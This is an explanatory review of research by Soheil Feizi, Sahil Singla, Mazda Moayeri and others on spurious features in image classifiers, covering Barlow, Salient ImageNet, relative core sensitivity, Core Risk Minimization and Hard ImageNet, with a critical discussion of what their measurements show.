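# Soheil Feizi's research on spurious features: Salient ImageNet, Hard ImageNet and what followed

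## 2020 to 2021: spurious features and the Barlow method for explaining errors

Soheil Feizi is an associate professor of computer science at the University of Maryland. In *Reliable & Trustworthy AI*, Feizi describes the research as developing methods for making AI systems trustworthy. Since 2021 Feizi has worked with Sahil Singla, Mazda Moayeri and others on a fault in computer vision models, which often recognise an object by what usually appears beside it. For example, a model may label a duck correctly because of the water around it. The water is a spurious feature, a visual feature that often appears with the object but is not part of it. The duck's head is a core feature, which is part of the object itself.

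An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list. Most of the classifiers in this research are neural networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs from Flickr and other search engines, with labels that people checked by hand. The usual version has 1,000 classes, each with 732 to 1,300 training images (about 1.28 million in total) and 50 validation images, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Standard training adjusts the network's weights to minimize its average error on the training images. Researchers then measure its accuracy on images they kept out of training.

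Those held-out images normally come from the same source as the training images, which limits what a high score can prove. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example of a network that sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network could tell them apart by shape, number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or position, and all three rules score equally well on a test set with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes around, accuracy fell to chance, so the network had learned position. Moving the shapes is a simple example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use.

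### Cows and chest X-rays

The best-known example in photographs concerns cows. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran three pictures through ClarifAI, a commercial image-tagging service. It returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for cows on an Alpine pasture, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore".

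In the same paper, Beery and colleagues also measured the effect systematically. They trained a classifier on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras at ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it at those ten and at nine new ones. The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones, with the same animal species in both. Cropping each picture to the animal cut the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%. The rate was still more than twice as high at the new locations, so the scenery around the animal is probably not the whole cause.

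Newer models have the same weakness. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds that ranged from closely related to unrelated. All 35 models they tested were less accurate at the unrelated end of the range than at the closely related end, by about 9 to 19 percentage points. The researchers also had six of the models classify backgrounds from which the object had been removed. These models named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. However, on a minority of backgrounds, more often human surroundings than nature scenes, accuracy rose as the mismatch grew.

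A medical case shows the mechanism more exactly. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, and also tested them on X-rays from Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it; guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai reached 0.931 on new X-rays from those two places and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

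Much of the first figure had little to do with lungs. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861. Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the hospital from the X-ray, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images. It relied partly on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but most other regions of the image were also enough to identify the hospital.

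The researchers then varied the link between hospital and pneumonia. The AUC was 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana when 5% of the training images from each hospital showed pneumonia. It rose to 0.899 internally but fell to 0.641 in Indiana when the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia, but the direction of the change is clear, and the design rules out most other explanations for it.

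Testing at a second hospital does not catch every shortcut. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) describes a typical one, in which a model for detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, can rely on the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. Because hospitals generally use drains, such a model could still do well on another hospital's archive. Zech and colleagues had already pointed out that it might miss emergency department patients who have not yet been treated.

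### Neural features and how to look at them

Finding such shortcuts one by one takes luck or a good hypothesis. Feizi's work instead examines the network's internal features. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with 50 layers, turns each picture into 2,048 numbers in its last layer before the class scores. Each number is the value of one neural feature. The score for a class is a weighted sum of these values, so if people could tell what each feature responds to, they could list the visual evidence behind a class.

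They mostly cannot in a network with standard training. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) took pairs of unrelated photographs and altered one until the network's features for it nearly matched those for the other. The altered photograph still looked the same to people. Such a network's features evidently depend on patterns that people do not see.

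Adversarial training reduces that dependence. Researchers first developed it as a defence against adversarial examples, images with tiny alterations that make a classifier fail. Its objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|_2 \le \rho} \ell\big(h_\theta(x'),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $h_\theta$ the network with weights $\theta$, and $\ell$ the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner part searches for the altered image $x'$ within distance $\rho$ of $x$ that gives the highest loss. The outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that image. Standard training uses the same formula with $x$ in place of $x'$ and no inner search.

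The protection lowers accuracy on ordinary images. With $\rho = 3$, Engstrom and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 correctly classified 57.90% of ordinary ImageNet test images and 35.16% of attacked ones, compared with 76.13% and 0.13% for a standard ResNet-50.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, use a small model to explain why adversarial training changes the features a network relies on. Suppose one visible feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, and many faint features each predict it only slightly better than chance. Standard training combines the faint features and gets above 99% accuracy, but an attacker can reverse them all by shifting each one slightly, which drops accuracy below 1%. A network trained against that attacker has to rely on the visible feature, which limits it to 95% accuracy. People don't notice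 small pixel changes either, so the features that survive adversarial training tend to be ones people can see.

An adversarially trained network is useful for detecting spurious features as well as core ones, because a spurious feature such as a stretch of water or a dog collar is also large and stable under small pixel changes. A feature that is easier to see is therefore not necessarily more relevant to the object.

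Three kinds of picture help a person name a neural feature:

- **Most activating images** are the photographs in the dataset for which the feature's value is highest. They often share several things, such as sky, water and ground, which leaves the feature's meaning open.
- **A heatmap** marks the responsible region. In ResNet-50 each neural feature is the average of a coarse grid of values over the image. Rescaling that grid to run from 0 to 1 and stretching it to the image's size gives a soft mask (the later papers call it a neural activation map), which the researchers overlay on the photograph in colour.
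- **A feature attack** alters the photograph step by step to raise the feature's value, so that whatever the feature responds to grows more prominent. For one feature the heatmaps fell on a monkey's body, tail and face in different photographs, and the attack amplified limbs and tail against a green background.

Feature attacks depend on adversarial training. Engstrom and colleagues found that applying the same procedure to a standard network usually produces an image that looks meaningless or much like the starting image.

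Heatmaps have worked poorly for a different purpose, checking individual predictions. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, measured how far heatmaps concentrated on the chest and added this measure to an error detector based on the classifier's confidence. This never improved the detector's AUC by more than 0.011.

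### How Barlow works

In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) built an error analysis method on these pictures and named it Barlow, after the perceptual psychologist Horace Barlow. Sahil Singla of the University of Maryland did the work as an intern at Microsoft Research, with co-authors Besmira Nushi, Shital Shah, Ece Kamar and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The acknowledgements thank Feizi, who is not an author, for feedback on the paper and throughout the project.

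Earlier tools for explaining failures on images relied on people to label visual attributes, which is slow and can miss attributes the network uses. Barlow instead uses the 2,048 features of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as its attributes. The network being inspected can be a different one, and the features then serve only as descriptions of the images.

Barlow analyzes one class at a time. For the class "purse", an engineer collects either all images with that label, to study purses the network missed, or all images the network classified as purses, to study false alarms. Barlow marks each image as a success or a failure. It then computes the mutual information between each neural feature and the failure mark, which measures how much knowing the feature's value reduces uncertainty about whether the network got the image wrong. It keeps the 20 features with the highest mutual information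 and fits a decision tree of at most three levels to them. The tree sorts the images into groups, called leaves, by testing conditions such as whether feature 1456 is below 0.3641.

A leaf's error rate is the share of its images that the network misclassified, and its error coverage is the share of all the errors in the collection that fall into it. Barlow reports leaves that are high on both. In the paper's evaluation, a leaf's error rate had to exceed the base error rate by 10 percentage points, and the leaf had to contain over 20% of the errors. A person then looks at the pictures of the feature behind the split and decides what the feature is.

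A standard ResNet-50 had a base error rate of 0.3085 on purses. Among images where feature 1456, which responds to buckles, was weak (below 0.3641), the error rate rose to 0.4179, and those images accounted for 64% of the errors. For a class of 1,300 images, these rates give 401 errors, 257 of them among the 615 images with little or no buckle. The other 685 images contain 144 errors, a rate of 21%.

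Both leaves have error rates below one half, so a tree used as a predictor would call every purse a success and catch no failures at all. Singla and colleagues therefore score a tree by its average leaf error rate, in which each leaf's error rate counts in proportion to its error coverage:

$$0.4179 \times 0.6409 + 0.2102 \times 0.3591 \approx 0.343$$

The excess over the base rate of 0.3085 measures how much the tree concentrates the errors. It is calculated on the images Barlow used to fit the tree, so it may not hold for new ones.

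A buckle is a core feature of a purse because it is part of the object. However, the network gives it too much weight and fails when it is missing, even though the rest of the purse is visible. Singla and colleagues call such a feature overemphasised. At one point they mistakenly describe the buckle as "correlated, not causal", but their introduction lists it as a feature that belongs to the class.

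The network was wrong on 20.93% of the images it labelled as Rhodesian Ridgebacks, a breed of dog, and on 31.84% of those in which a feature for dog collars was weak. This feature is spurious because a collar is not part of any breed.

The two trees look alike, and their numbers don't distinguish an overemphasised feature from a spurious one. A person has to judge which it is, and the remedy depends on that judgement. Singla and colleagues suggest masking buckles in the training images of purses and adding images of Ridgebacks without collars. They also acknowledge that the analysis is correlational. Purses without a visible buckle might be harder to recognise for another reason, and Barlow would produce the same split.

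How often the method finds a qualifying leaf depends on how the images are grouped and how many levels of questions each tree can have. For the standard ResNet-50, with images grouped by their true label, it found one in 59.6% of the 1,000 classes using one question per tree and in 90.0% using three levels of questions. When images were grouped by the network's prediction, those figures fell to 21.1% and 64.9%.

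### Whether people can use it

The steps after the tree depend on people interpreting the visualisations correctly. Singla and colleagues showed 1,200 visualisations to 312 crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and collected 5,971 answers. More than 800 of the features had average ratings above 3 for both ease of description and confidence. When asked which view helped most, workers chose the heatmaps in 43% of answers, the feature attacks in 18%, both in 32% and neither in 7%.

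Workers' ease and confidence are weaker evidence than agreement between them, and their agreement was inconsistent. The paper lists one scuba-diver feature among the easy ones, but the five workers described it as "tube or human", "glowing faces", "black", "monkey-like" and "square face".

The second study involved 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft, who each spent an hour examining the errors of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. All 14 could describe the features in at least one of the two groups of images they inspected, and ten could do so in both. Those who struggled either saw features that mixed two concepts, such as sky and wires, or could not tell how the image related to the feature's value. Several spotted spurious features without being given a list, including one who noticed that the network was using what looked like a hair detector to recognize seat belts. Participants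 most often proposed collecting more data to fix the errors. They did not test their proposals, so the study supports Barlow as a source of hypotheses but does not show whether acting on them would reduce errors.

Barlow's main limit is that it starts from a list of mistakes, so it misses spurious features that cause no errors in the dataset. Suppose every Ridgeback in a dataset wore a collar and a network recognised all of them by the collar alone. No image would be marked as a failure, every feature's mutual information with failure would be zero, and the tree would have nothing to split. The network would still fail on a Ridgeback without a collar. Singla and Feizi (2021) identified this gap in *Salient ImageNet* and chose features for their own dataset without using errors.

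## October 2021 to March 2022: how Salient ImageNet finds and measures spurious features

In *Causal ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) examined the features that contribute most to a network's prediction of a class, so their method did not depend on errors as Barlow did. They later retitled the paper *Salient ImageNet* and renamed causal features "core features".

In Singla and Feizi's final wording, a core feature is one that is always part of the definition of the object, while fingers, for example, are spurious for the class "band aid". They had first told crowd workers that a feature was spurious if removing it would leave the label unchanged. Workers then marked a dog's limbs as spurious, because people can still recognise a dog without seeing its limbs. By that test, almost any single part of an object would be spurious. Under the final wording, limbs are core because they are part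 of the dog.

The same visual feature can be core for one class and spurious for another. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) give the example of a neural feature that probably responds to mountains. This feature is core for the classes "mountain", "valley" and "volcano", and spurious for "alpine ibex", "marmot" and "ski".

### From neural features to labelled regions

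The method starts from the 2,048 neural features of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Asking people about every feature for every ImageNet class would take about two million questions, so Singla and Feizi rank the features first. For class $i$, they collect the training images that the network assigns to that class and compute an importance score for each feature $j$:

$$\mathrm{IV}_{i,j} = \bar{r}_j(i)\; w_{i,j}$$

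Here $\bar{r}_j(i)$ is the feature's average value over those images, and $w_{i,j}$ is its weight in the class score. Their product is the feature's average contribution to that score. Singla and Feizi keep the five features with the highest average contributions.

Singla and Feizi applied this to 232 classes, which gave 1,160 class-feature pairs. They chose the classes on which a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one were most or least accurate, so the classes were not a random sample.

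Five crowd workers then judged each pair. They saw the five images that activated the feature most, with heatmaps and feature attacks, alongside the class name, its definition and three example photographs. They decided whether the highlighted region was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. If most chose a separate object or the background, Singla and Feizi labelled the feature spurious for that class. The workers relied mainly on the heatmaps. In their written reasons, they mentioned the "highlighted" regions more than 1,200 times and the "amplified" ones, meaning the feature attacks, 29 times.

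Salient ImageNet classified 160 of the pairs as spurious and 1,000 as core, based on the workers' answers. 93 of the 232 classes had at least one spurious feature.

Five images per feature are too few to measure a network's accuracy. Singla and Feizi therefore took the 65 training images of each class with the highest value of the feature, about 5% of the class, and assumed the workers' label held for all of them. To check this assumption for the spurious features, they showed workers the five images with the highest values and the five with the lowest from each set of 65. For 152 of the 160 features (95%), most workers agreed that the heatmaps marked the same thing in both groups. Each image's neural activation map serves as a mask for the feature's region. The resulting dataset, Salient ImageNet, has 52,521 images.

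The limit of five features per class leaves some spurious features out. Singla and Feizi found more of them at the fourth and fifth ranks than at the first three, which suggests there are others further down. Choosing features by their average contribution also favours those that appear in most images of a class. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) found that the top five features for "hummingbird" responded to similar groups of pictures and that none of them was the bird feeder, although about 30% of the hummingbird training images show all or part of one. Neuhaus and colleagues found the feeder by looking for combinations of features that vary between images of the same class.

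The method also misses cues that have no particular location, because workers judge a highlighted region and the later tests add noise to that region. If a network recognised a class by the lighting or colour tint of the whole photograph, no mask could separate that cue from the object.

### Adding noise to a region

With the masks, researchers can disturb one region of an image and see whether a network still recognises the object. The network they test can be any image classifier, not only the one that produced the masks. Singla and Feizi alter an image $x$ as follows:

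$$x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

Here $m$ is the mask, $z$ is random Gaussian noise, $\odot$ multiplies the two pixel by pixel, and $\sigma$ sets the noise strength, usually 0.25. Pixels where the mask is 1 receive the full noise, and pixels where it is 0 do not change.

Painting the region black would remove the feature more thoroughly, but standard networks are not trained on photographs with black patches, so accuracy could fall because of the patch itself and not the loss of the feature. Noise at this strength leaves the content visible, which also limits the damage when a mask is inaccurate. Noise can still cause a similar problem, because its texture may cause errors even in a region the network would not otherwise use.

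For the class "drake", a striking case, a standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of its training images. Adding noise to either of two spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding noise to any of three core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. Each drop was measured on 65 images, so 41.5 points is 27 fewer correct answers and 4.6 points is three fewer.

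In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region. This criterion is lenient, since a class qualifies if just one pair of spurious and core features differs this much.

The regions also differ in size, and a larger mask lets in more noise in total. Singla and Feizi therefore repeated the test for 15 of these classes, raising $\sigma$ for the smaller regions until the average amount of noise was about equal. They report similar trends, but the individual results are mixed:

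| Class | Drop from core noise, σ = 0.25 | Drop from core noise, matched amount | Drop from spurious noise, σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake (largest core drop, smallest spurious drop) | 4.6 | 16.9 | 41.5 |
| Wok | 1.5 | 3.1 | 46.2 |
| House finch | 3.1 | 60.0 | 24.6 |
| Coucal | 0.0 | 41.5 | 27.7 |
| Jacamar | 0.0 | 38.5 | 21.5 |

The drops are in percentage points. Noise on the spurious region still caused a clearly larger drop in 11 of the 15 classes, including drake. The two drops were almost equal for the bulbul, and noise on the spurious region caused the smaller drop for the house finch, coucal and jacamar. So there is good evidence that ResNet-50 depends on a drake's surroundings, but probably fewer than 34 classes show the same pattern.

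### What equal drops can prove

Singla and Feizi also combined the masks into two overall measures. Core accuracy is a network's accuracy when noise covers all the known spurious regions of an image, and spurious accuracy is its accuracy when noise covers the core regions. A network that relies on the object should have high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy.

They compared four networks with standard training: ResNet-50, the related Wide ResNet-50-2, and two sizes of EfficientNet, a newer design. At every noise level, accuracy fell by similar amounts whether the noise was on core or spurious regions. Singla and Feizi concluded that the networks do not distinguish between the two when they predict a class.

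The equal drops fit that conclusion but do not establish it. Suppose a network relied only on the duck, and the mask for the water also covered half of the duck. Noise on the "water" would lower the network's accuracy, and the network would appear to use the water. Averaging over many classes can also hide that spurious regions matter more for some classes, such as drake, if core regions matter more for others.

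Singla, Moayeri and Feizi later identified three faults in the two measures:

- **Different images.** Core accuracy used only images with a spurious mask, and spurious accuracy used only images with a core mask. The two averages therefore covered different pictures and even different classes.
- **Less reliable spurious masks.** In a larger check, workers confirmed that the masks marked the same thing across images for 96.5% of core features but only 86.8% of spurious ones.
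- **Overlap.** Activation maps are coarse, so a mask for the background often covered part of the object as well.

A spurious region can also lower the score of its own class. Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, took class and feature pairs from Salient ImageNet and located the regions again with newer segmentation tools. They then measured how adding a region changed the class score as they varied how much of the rest of the image was visible. In one picture of a stove, adding the fire raised the score for "stove" when little else was visible, but lowered it from 9.00 to 7.80 when much of the stove was visible. Nagarajan and colleagues kept only regions with this kind of reversal, so their results do not measure how common it is. The reversals do show that noise on a spurious region could help a network on some images and hurt it on others, which an average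 drop would conceal.

### Salient ImageNet-1M

To fix the measures and provide enough images for training, Singla and colleagues extended the dataset to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Crowd workers judged 3,840 new pairs, which brought the total to 5,000. Of these, 4,370 are core and 630 are spurious. The spurious ones belong to 357 classes, and in 15 of those classes all five features are spurious. At least one spurious feature was found in 40% of the first 232 classes and 34% of the other 768, so the earlier choice of extreme classes had made little difference.

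The new dataset, Salient ImageNet-1M, has 226,946 test images and 1,054,221 training images. Its website, Salient Imagenet, lists 6,405,835 masks, five for every image. Workers checked only a sample from the 260 images with the highest value of each feature. This check supports about 1.1 million core masks, and masks outside that group may be less accurate.

For the new measures, Singla and colleagues use the same images for both accuracies and no longer need spurious masks. They merge each image's core masks into one and treat everything outside it as non-core. Core accuracy is now the model's accuracy when noise is added to the whole non-core area.

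Core masks often cover only part of the object, so Singla and colleagues first enlarge them. They replace each pixel of the mask with the highest value in the 5-by-5 square around it and repeat this 15 times, which extends the mask by 30 pixels in every direction on an image 224 pixels wide. The dilated mask covers more of the object but also includes some of the background around it. A dog's collar, for example, would usually fall inside the mask and count as core.

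The two accuracies have another weakness when researchers compare networks. A network that tolerates noise well loses little accuracy wherever the noise falls, so its core and spurious accuracy are close together whatever it relies on. Singla and colleagues correct for this with relative core sensitivity (RCS):

$$\mathrm{RCS} = \frac{\mathrm{acc}^{(C)} - \mathrm{acc}^{(S)}}{2\min(\bar{a},\,1-\bar{a})}, \qquad \bar{a} = \frac{\mathrm{acc}^{(C)} + \mathrm{acc}^{(S)}}{2}$$

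The average of the two accuracies, $\bar{a}$, represents the model's general tolerance of noise. The denominator is the largest possible gap between two accuracies with that average. If $\bar{a}$ is below one half, the gap is largest when spurious accuracy is 0 and core accuracy is $2\bar{a}$. If $\bar{a}$ is above one half, the gap is largest when core accuracy is 1 and spurious accuracy is $2\bar{a}-1$, a gap of $2(1-\bar{a})$.

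Suppose two networks each have a 20-point gap between core and spurious accuracy. The first has a core accuracy of 70% and a spurious accuracy of 50%. Its average is 60%, its largest possible gap is 80 points, and its RCS is 20/80 = 0.25. The second has a core accuracy of 30% and a spurious accuracy of 10%. Its average is 20%, its largest possible gap is 40 points, and its RCS is 20/40 = 0.5. The second network's RCS is twice as high, although it is much less accurate under noise.

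A network with a spurious accuracy of zero gets a perfect RCS of 1 even if its core accuracy is only 5%. RCS therefore compares a network's sensitivity to the object with its sensitivity to the surroundings, and is a poor measure of overall reliability.

### The comparison of 42 models

Singla and colleagues applied these measures to 42 models available in early 2022. Most were convolutional networks, such as ResNet-50, which pass small filters over the image, or vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and relate the patches to each other. The average RCS was 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for transformers. The transformer versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, had the lowest scores. CLIP can classify images without training on ImageNet labels ("zero-shot") by choosing the class description that best matches the image.

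The table gives five of the models, with accuracies in per cent:

| Model | Type | No noise | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 92.2 | 84.5 | 57.6 | 0.46 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | Convolutional | 87.2 | 91.2 | 82.3 | 0.33 |
| DeiT-B/16 | Transformer | 95.8 | 94.6 | 91.6 | 0.22 |
| ViT-T/16 | Transformer | 61.1 | 36.8 | 11.7 | 0.52 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Zero-shot transformer | 73.1 | 65.4 | 55.8 | 0.12 |

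Singla and colleagues interpret the averages as evidence that transformers rely more on spurious features. That conclusion depends heavily on the correction for noise tolerance. Noise outside the object lowered DeiT-B/16's accuracy by 1.1 points and ResNet-50's by 7.8, yet DeiT-B/16's RCS is less than half of ResNet-50's. ViT-T/16, which has the highest RCS of any transformer in the comparison, also lost the most accuracy to noise in the non-core area.

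The same paper also reports results without the correction. For each of 43 spurious features, Singla and colleagues list how much accuracy several models lost when noise covered only that feature. The transformer ViT-B/32 lost less than ResNet-50 on 42 of the 43. For example, when noise covered a background feature of the three-toed sloth, ResNet-50 lost 64.6 points and ViT-B/32 lost 4.6. The 43 features are chosen examples, and ViT-B/32 may simply tolerate noise better, but these results don't support the idea that transformers generally depend more on spurious features.

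The result for CLIP is more consistent. The CLIP version of ViT-B/32 lost more accuracy than the ordinary ViT-B/32 on 38 of the same 43 features. On the sloth images, CLIP's accuracy fell from 67.7% to zero. The test images come from ImageNet's training set, so the ordinary models had already learned their labels and CLIP had not, which may affect the comparison.

An earlier study partly supports the ranking of transformers and convolutional networks. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) compared 17 models on about 5,000 images with masks of the whole object and also found transformers less sensitive to the object relative to its background. That makes faulty masks a less likely explanation for the ranking. However, the study introduced the formula that became RCS, so its result depends on the same correction.

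The cause of the difference is also unknown. Singla and colleagues suggest it may arise because transformers lack the built-in assumptions about images that convolutional networks have. It could also arise, they write, because transformers usually train on heavily altered images in which the object itself may be damaged. They call for more experiments.

EfficientNet-B4's accuracy rose by four points when noise covered the non-core area, and three other convolutional networks also improved slightly, which shows that noise does more than remove evidence. Researchers have still kept using the test. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) used it to check a different measure of reliance, and the two measures agreed on most images.

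Singla and colleagues also studied errors without adding noise. For each class, they compared the neural features of images that the adversarially trained ResNet-50 wrongly assigned to that class with those of correctly recognised images. In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned images had weaker core features and stronger spurious ones, as expected if the spurious features had caused the mistakes. In one case, the network labelled a fireboat as an airship, apparently because of a cloudy sky. In 17 classes the pattern was the opposite, and the spurious features helped separate real members of the class from other images. For example, the network recognised a matchstick by its flame when most of the matchstick was outside the picture.

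## 2022: Hard ImageNet, training on core features and the cost of adversarial training

Standard training doesn't teach a network to rely on the object rather than its surroundings, because the label "drake" doesn't specify whether it refers to the duck or the water. Salient ImageNet-1M had enough masked images for training as well as testing, so Singla and colleagues used it to try an alternative they called Core Risk Minimization.

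### Training with noise outside the object

The method adds noise outside the core mask while the network is learning:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)}\left[\mathbb{E}_{z}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(x + z \odot (1-c)),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here $c$ is the core mask, 1 on core pixels and 0 elsewhere, and $z$ is random Gaussian noise. As before, $x$ is the image, $y$ its label, $f_\theta$ the network and $\ell$ the loss. The core pixels stay intact, so they become more reliable evidence than the other pixels.

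Averaging over all possible noise would take too long, so Singla and colleagues drew one noise pattern per image. The networks began to fit the noise itself and became less accurate on ordinary images. Leaving the noise out of about half the training batches, chosen at random, gave a better balance. They also tried adding a penalty to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{sal} = \left\|(1-c) \odot \nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x),y)\right\|^2$$

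The gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ measures how much a small change to each pixel would change the loss, so the penalty is high when small changes outside the core mask would affect the loss.

They trained ResNet-50 networks four times with each method. The table gives average accuracies in per cent, with the variation between runs:

| Training | No noise | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
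| Standard | 74.37 ± 0.67 | 52.02 ± 1.95 | 12.12 ± 1.75 |
| Noise only | 73.74 ± 0.69 | 59.23 ± 6.36 | 11.49 ± 5.67 |
| Gradient penalty only | 75.06 ± 0.11 | 54.37 ± 1.66 | 12.37 ± 2.39 |
| Both | 74.95 ± 0.19 | 63.86 ± 2.92 | 8.97 ± 2.95 |

Using both raised core accuracy by 11.84 percentage points. Accuracy without noise rose by 0.58 points, less than the variation between standard runs.

Both the training and the test add Gaussian noise outside the object, so a network could learn to ignore a noisy background and still depend on a clean one. The gradient penalty, which involves no noise, raised core accuracy by just 2.35 points on its own. Singla and colleagues evaluated these networks only on Salient ImageNet-1M, so the results don't show whether they would do better on photographs with unusual backgrounds.

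One can also object to the aim itself, because spurious features can be good evidence. A match's flame may be so bright that it hides the match, but it is still evidence that a match is there. Adding noise to the flame lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy on matchsticks from 96.9% to 53.8%. Singla and colleagues accept the point, and their training objective allows for it. If the core features are absent or unknown, setting the whole mask to 1 removes the noise and restores standard training.

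However, this exception probably did not work as intended in their experiments. They built each training mask from the activation maps of the class's core features, even if the image activated those features only weakly. Each map is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a photograph with the match outside the frame would still get a mask, and the flame could still get noise.

### Hard ImageNet

Core Risk Minimization needs core masks, and Salient ImageNet-1M had none for the 15 classes in which all five inspected features were spurious. For *Hard ImageNet* (2022), Moayeri, Singla and Feizi had crowd workers draw masks for these classes by hand. Nine of the classes relate to sport: baseball player, volleyball, hockey puck, ski, dog sled, snorkel, swimming cap, balance beam and horizontal bar. The other six are howler monkey, sunglasses, miniskirt, seat belt, patio and the space bar of a keyboard.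 For dog sled, the five features responded to dogs, trees and snow.

The dataset has 19,097 training images and 750 validation images. Workers first had to pass a drawing test. Five of them outlined the object in each validation image, and the final mask contains the pixels that most of them marked.

For comparison, Moayeri and colleagues used RIVAL10, the dataset from *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*. It has about 26,000 photographs from 20 ImageNet classes, grouped into ten common types such as bird, car and ship, and it also includes hand-drawn masks. The researchers ran three tests on a standard ResNet-50 and a small version of the transformer DeiT.

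Moayeri and colleagues removed the object from pictures in three ways. They painted it grey, painted a grey box over it to hide its outline too, or covered that box with a neighbouring piece of the picture. In each version, the off-the-shelf DeiT, choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, still gave the original label for more than half of the Hard ImageNet pictures, several times its rate for RIVAL10. When a neighbouring piece covered the object, Swin, another transformer, gave the original label for 59.3% of Hard ImageNet pictures and 18.5% of RIVAL10 pictures.

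A classifier has to return some label, so they also checked the probability it assigned to the original class and found the same pattern. The test shows that the surroundings are often enough for the prediction, but the network may still use the object when it is present. People might also guess "dog sled" from a team of dogs in the snow.

One test adds noise to either the whole object or the whole background and measures relative foreground sensitivity. Singla and colleagues adapted relative core sensitivity from this measure, keeping the formula but changing where the noise is added. On Hard ImageNet the score was often negative, meaning that noise on the background lowered accuracy more than noise on the object.

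Because a large background receives more noise in total than a small object, Moayeri and colleagues repeated the test with the same total amount of noise in each region. The scores were still lower than on RIVAL10 in most comparisons, except that networks with a retrained final layer scored about the same on both datasets at low noise levels.

One of the three tests in Hard ImageNet measured how much the object overlapped with heatmaps from GradCAM, a method that marks the image regions most important to a prediction. The score is the area the heatmap and object share divided by the total area they cover. It was lower for Hard ImageNet, but this is the weakest of the three tests. A coarse heatmap cannot fit a thin ski closely even if the network is using the ski. In the earlier RIVAL10 study, heatmap overlap was also similar for models whose relative foreground sensitivity differed greatly.

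### Small objects away from the centre

Moayeri and colleagues found that Hard ImageNet objects fill less of the picture than RIVAL10 objects and are less often in the middle. Standard preprocessing crops ImageNet test images to a central square, which removes at most a quarter of a RIVAL10 object but sometimes an entire Hard ImageNet object. When the whole object is cropped out, a network can get the answer right only from the surroundings.

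Object size and position cannot explain why models rely on spurious features in every class. Howler monkeys and baseball players are relatively large and central in their images, and Moayeri and colleagues suggest that models rely on foliage and baseball fields in these classes because they are easy to recognise.

Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, tested the explanation by changing size and position directly. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs along their bounding boxes and used an image-editing model to fill the holes. They then pasted each object, at one of three sizes, into the centre or top right corner of its own background or a random one. They called the dataset Hard-Spurious-ImageNet. A ResNet-50 that scored 80.20% on the original photographs had these accuracies, in per cent:

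| Object's share of the picture | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Random background, centre | Random background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 72.43 | 70.22 | 55.85 | 55.62 |
| 9/64 | 62.19 | 56.80 | 23.37 | 24.19 |
| 1/16 | 45.79 | 36.74 | 11.83 | 6.78 |

The object's size mattered much more than its position. For central objects, changing the background lowered accuracy by 17 points at the largest size and 34 at the smallest. Shrinking an object also removes detail, which is probably why accuracy fell by 27 points even on the object's own background. But it fell by 44 points on random backgrounds, so the loss of detail does not explain the whole drop.

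Some backgrounds reduced accuracy more than others. In a second version of the dataset, Fatima and colleagues placed animals, mostly dogs, on backgrounds from classes that a network could often recognise without the object, such as snorkel and volleyball. ResNet-50 recognised none of these animals when they were shown at the smallest size in the corner of the image.

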